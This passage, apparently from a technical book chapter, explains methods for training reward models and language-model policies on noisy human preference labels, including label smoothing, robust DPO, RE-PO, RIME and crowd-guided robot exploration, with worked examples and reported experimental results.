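A shorter response that should win 70% of the labels now wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and loses, whereas with random flips it would have won 62%. Unlike random errors, these errors always favour the longer response, so collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's bias towards length.

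Random errors can also make a reward model depend more on length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about length or anything else, so this tendency must come from the network or the way it trains, and good labels apparently reduce it.

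*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a training method called GAPO on labels flipped at random and on labels flipped to favour shorter responses. The paper reports higher accuracy for GAPO than for other noise-resistant methods in both tests. The flips were artificial, however, and a real crowd's habits are harder to identify.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε. Let L(A) be the usual loss for a label in favour of A, and L(B) the loss for a label in favour of B. A recorded label for A then adds

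(1 − ε)L(A) + εL(B)

Label smoothing uses the same soft label for every comparison, giving probability 1 − ε to the option the annotator chose. With ε = 0.1, a single label stops widening the gap between the two options' scores once it reaches 2.20, so memorising a wrong label does less damage.

Label smoothing does not undo the flips, though, because it has the same effect on the average loss as flipping the labels a second time. In the example with 20% flips, smoothing turns the observed 74% into 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, and the inferred gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

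Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that does undo random flips on average. It gives weight x to the loss for the recorded label and weight y to the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the right label is A. With probability 1 − ε, the dataset contains A and the loss is xL(A) + yL(B). With probability ε, it contains B and the loss is xL(B) + yL(A). The average equals L(A), the loss without any flips, if

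(1 − ε)x + εy = 1 and εx + (1 − ε)y = 0

Solving these equations gives x = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and y = −ε/(1 − 2ε). A recorded label for A therefore adds

[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 20%, this loss turns the observed 74% into (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%, the true value. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply the method to DPO and call the result robust DPO. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

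Both formulas use one flip rate for all comparisons, and the developer has to supply it. Overestimating it is dangerous with the unbiased loss. If the developer assumes 30% when the true rate is 20%, the corrected probability is (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 110%, which is impossible, and training widens the gap without limit. Assuming 10% gives 80%, which is too low but much less harmful.

The flip rate is hard to estimate from the labels alone, since errors and genuine disagreement can produce the same split. A developer can estimate the rate by having experts relabel a sample of comparisons with an obvious winner.

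As the flip rate approaches 50%, the unbiased loss becomes unstable because it is a small difference between two large quantities. It is 3L(A) − 2L(B) at 40% and 25.5L(A) − 24.5L(B) at 49%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. The number of labels needed grows with the square of this factor, so matching the guarantee for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many labels at 20%, 25 times as many at 40% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. Label smoothing remains stable, but its target also approaches 50%, so the reward model learns almost no difference between the options. At 50% the labels are random, and no correction can help.

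The unbiased loss has a further weakness when each comparison has only one label. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens in favour of the answer labelled as better, however wide the gap already is. Its derivative with respect to the gap is always at least ε/(1 − 2ε) in size, or 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%. Opposite labels on similar comparisons normally stop the gap from growing indefinitely, but a network that can memorise individual comparisons can keep widening the gap on each one, including those with wrong labels.

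Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on artificially flipped labels and on real ones. In the first test, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was close to 1 for a positive review. The researchers removed pairs with similar rewards and then flipped 40% of the labels. In the second test, they trained language models on labels from Bai and colleagues' crowd annotators and used other language models to judge the results.

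| Training data | Measure | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% artificial flips, DPO | Average reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, 40% artificial flips, separate reward model | Average reward | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Chat, real labels, GPT-2 Large with DPO | Gain in win rate | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Chat, real labels, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) with DPO | Gain in win rate | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

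Robust DPO trained on artificially flipped labels did as well as ordinary DPO trained on clean ones. Conditions were ideal, since the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. With real labels, its advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller, at two to five points. The flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried four values and chose 10% because it gave the highest accuracy on part of the test set. Choosing it this way may have slightly favoured their method.

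Label smoothing helped the separate reward model but made DPO worse in all three tests. Its extra shrinkage could be the reason, since the rewards determine the policy directly in DPO.

In 2026, researchers still often test methods by flipping labels at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares methods with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Real errors are less uniform, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more of them.

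*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the flip probability vary with features of the comparison. This could describe an error that depends on response length, which a single flip rate cannot. But the labels alone don't show whether a tendency to choose long responses is an error or, as with Joy, a preference.

### RE-PO: a probability for every label

RE-PO, short for robust enhanced policy optimization, estimates how likely each individual label is to be right. It adapts the EM procedure of Crowd-BT to language models. Let p be the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded answer, and η the annotator's reliability. The expectation step computes the probability that the label is correct:

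w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The maximization step trains the policy with w as a soft label and sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, the program works in small batches and moves η a tenth of the way towards each new average.

When there are no annotator identifiers, RE-PO treats all labels as coming from one "virtual annotator" with a single reliability. Suppose this reliability is 0.9. Early in training, the policy has no strong preference in most comparisons, so p is near 0.5, w is near 0.9, and the method works like label smoothing. Later, a label that closely matches the policy's preference (p = 0.95) gets a w of 0.99, while one that strongly conflicts with it (p = 0.05) gets 0.32. The second label still pulls the policy towards the recorded answer, but with a derivative of 0.27 instead of 0.95.

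As long as η is above 0.5, w is larger than p, so RE-PO weakens a doubtful label's effect on training but never reverses it. Cao and colleagues write that training on a very doubtful label moves towards the opposite answer, but their formula doesn't do this. RE-PO is therefore more cautious than a method that reverses suspicious labels.

Without annotator identifiers, RE-PO cannot distinguish reliable annotators from unreliable ones. Suppose half the labels come from people who are right 95% of the time and half from people who are right 65% of the time. The virtual annotator's reliability is then 0.80, and every label gets a w of 0.80 when the policy favors neither response. RE-PO can therefore detect a wrong label only if the label contradicts a preference the policy learned from other labels or already had before training.

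Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates find an annotator's true reliability if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly. A developer with such a model would hardly need the labels, so the theorem gives little assurance in practice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. But in a test with artificial errors and a small language model, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

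The table shows their results with DPO as win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The labels in the UltraFeedback-based datasets come from automatic scoring models and have no annotator identifiers. MultiPref has human labels with annotator identifiers, so RE-PO could estimate each annotator's reliability separately.

| Data and starting model | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | RE-PO |
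|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | – | – | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | – | – | 41.1% |

Cao and colleagues also combined RE-PO with three other training methods on the UltraFeedback data. With DPO included, RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight combinations of method and model, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing raised it in four of the eight and lowered it in the other four. Robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on Mistral and clearly worse on Llama, so its earlier success doesn't carry over to every dataset.

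The largest gain depends on well-chosen settings. For Mistral, the win rate was 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but about 31% when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. Changing how fast η adapts gave win rates between 30% and 33%. All of these are better than ordinary DPO's 28.5%, but a developer who can't tune the settings would gain perhaps two to five points.

The MultiPref results are the best evidence that RE-PO helps with real annotator errors. But RE-PO had the annotators' identifiers in that experiment, so the results don't show how well it works when the annotators are unknown. Training on MultiPref again with the identifiers removed would test this directly.

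### RIME: dropping or reversing suspect labels

RIME is a method for robots that learn from comparisons of clips. It looks at each label's ordinary loss, −log P(recorded answer), which is large when the label surprises the reward model. At every update, the program sorts the labels into three groups:

- It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
- It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the reward model gives the recorded answer a probability under 0.1%.
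- It leaves out the labels in between, though they can return in a later update.

RIME sets its lower threshold by approximating the smallest loss a wrong label could have, then adding a margin. For example, if every correct label has a loss of at most 0.2, the reward model gives every right answer a probability of at least exp(−0.2), or about 82%. A wrong label then has a probability of at most about 18%, so its loss is at least about 1.71. RIME adds the margin because correct labels can also have high losses when the robot does something new. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one.

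This argument fails for close comparisons. If two clips are equally good, either answer has a loss of 0.69. When correct labels can have a loss that high, the bound for wrong labels is also 0.69, so the loss can't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

Early filtering mistakes can also lead to later ones, because a wrongly filtered label affects the reward model that filters the next labels. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the reward model a "warm start". Before any labels arrive, the robot explores, earning a reward for seeking unfamiliar situations, and the reward model learns to predict that reward.

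With 30% artificial flips and 1,000 labels, a simulated walking robot scored 741 with RIME, compared with 431 for ordinary training and 425 for label smoothing. A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total, scored 572. Without the warm start, RIME scored 457. The warm start mattered less in a button-pressing task with 20,000 labels, where the success rate was 80% with it, 65% without it and 22% for ordinary training. Even with RIME, halving the number of labels to 500 lowered the walking robot's score to 493.

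Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with real people. Five students from unrelated fields, who knew nothing about robotics, gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They received no guidance beyond the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward formula written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than one trained without it.

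This is encouraging, but the errors were probably not random flips. If labels are wrong at random 40% of the time, each carries 0.03 bits, so 100 of them carry less than three bits, which is very little for learning a backflip. The students more likely made most of their errors on close pairs, or had a slightly different idea of a good backflip from the experts. In either case, their labels would have been more useful than labels with the same rate of random errors. The test also involved only five people and one task.

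### Rare labels that are correct

A filter like RIME can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones that the reward model hasn't yet learned to predict. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, so correct labels about rare situations look wrong for longer.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, of which 2,000 are wrong. Among the 8,000 correct ones, 200 reject an attractive response because its link is dead. Most annotators don't open links, so the reward model scores the attractive response higher. If a filter removes 1,600 of the wrong labels and 160 of these 200, the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 95%, but only 40 labels remain from which the reward model can learn to penalize dead links. A test on ordinary comparisons would show an improvement without revealing this loss.

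The published experiments on RIME don't measure this loss. They report how well the robots perform, and a robot can walk or press a button without learning from rare labels. Filtering also wastes consistently reversed labels, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, but inverting them would require annotator identifiers.

Developers can reduce the risk by having an expert relabel a random sample of the labels the filter removed. If many of them were correct, the threshold is too strict. Developers can also compare removal rates across types of comparison. If a filter removes 60% of labels on comparisons with dead links but 15% elsewhere, the cause is probably a gap in the reward model rather than careless annotators. Giving suspicious labels less weight, as RE-PO does, is safer than removing them, though it still reduces the influence of rare correct labels.

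A recent experiment seems to support strict filtering. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on part of Bai and colleagues' dataset and used it to label the remaining comparisons. They kept only the 30% of its labels in which it was most confident. Larger models trained on these labels did better than models trained on the human labels for all the remaining comparisons.

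The small model may have averaged out random human errors, since it learned from many similar comparisons. But another reward model scored the results, and its scores probably favor the common, clear-cut preferences that the filter keeps, so they could easily fail to reflect the loss of a rare preference. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once because of the computation required.

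### Keeping the reward model stable

A developer can limit how much the labels change the reward model, rather than judge each label. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, found that contradictory labels made the learned rewards fluctuate as new labels arrived. The policy was then trained toward a changing goal and often collapsed.

Their reward model first converts the robot's situation and action into a normal distribution over a list of latent numbers. It draws a value from this distribution and computes the reward from it. Training minimises

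label loss + φ × KL(distribution for this situation and action, fixed prior)

The prior is the same for every input, so encoding small distinctions between situations increases the KL penalty and has to reduce the label loss considerably to compensate. Variational preference learning uses a similar term, but its latent variable describes the annotator. Here the latent variable describes what the robot is doing, so the method needs no annotator identifiers.

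Xue and colleagues needed a large weight, φ, on this penalty, although developers usually give such penalties a small one. In a simulated running task, the score rose from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600 as they raised φ from 1 to 10 to 100. The range of predicted rewards also narrowed as φ increased.

The method trains several reward models and combines their predictions. It gives more weight to models whose distributions are further from the prior, on the assumption that a model without information about a situation stays close to the prior. If two models have KL divergences from the prior of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. But a model that has memorised a wrong label can also be far from the prior, so the distance measures confidence rather than accuracy. Even so, training was steadier with these weights than with a simple average.

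In the main tests, 100 simulated annotators labelled clips. Their faults were drawn at random and were much the same as those of the simulated crowds in Crowd-PrefRL. A walking robot trained on these labels in the ordinary way scored about half of what it scored with perfect labels. Xue and colleagues' method recovered almost all of the difference. The method had no clear advantage with a single imperfect annotator, but its advantage grew with ten and then a hundred annotators.

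Although the title refers to diverse preferences, the simulated annotators all followed the same true reward and differed only in their errors, so the results don't show that the method can handle people who want different things.

### Using crowd judgements only for exploration

For some tasks, researchers can design training so that wrong labels cannot change the goal. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) used crowd judgements to suggest where a robot should explore, and let the robot learn from its own experience how to get there.

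Suppose a robot arm has to move an object to a marked position. Annotators see two situations the robot has already reached and choose the one closer to the goal. A Bradley–Terry model turns their answers into an estimated distance for every situation. The program then picks a situation to return to, usually one with a small estimated distance, and the robot tries random actions from there. If three situations have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the program chooses them with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4% at a typical setting. The robot therefore sometimes explores from situations that annotators wrongly judged to be far from the goal.

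The policy learns from the recorded attempts through hindsight relabelling. If the robot tried to move an object to the marked position but left it at the edge of the table, the program stores the attempt as an example of how to move an object to the edge. That example is correct whatever the annotators thought. As the robot explores further, its examples eventually include some that reach the marked position.

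If the reward model gives too high a score to positions near the table's edge, the robot in this design spends more time exploring there, but its instruction to reach the marked position stays the same. In ordinary preference learning, the same error teaches the robot to leave the object at the edge. Torne and colleagues report that simulated robots learned multi-stage tasks from 2,678 labels by 109 crowd annotators, about 25 each. Annotators could answer at any time, and the robot kept learning between answers.

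Torne and colleagues argue that the policy converges to the best solution even if all the feedback is wrong or missing, but their guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. If most annotators steer the robot away from a narrow passage that leads to the goal, it may not find the passage in a reasonable time.

The design also requires a goal that a program can recognise without human judgement. A program can check whether a robot has put an object in the right place, but there is no similar check for whether a chat model's answer is tactful or clear. Even for robots, the method teaches them how to reach a goal but not which way people would prefer. For example, a robot trained this way could still block the television while crossing one of PlanIt's living rooms.
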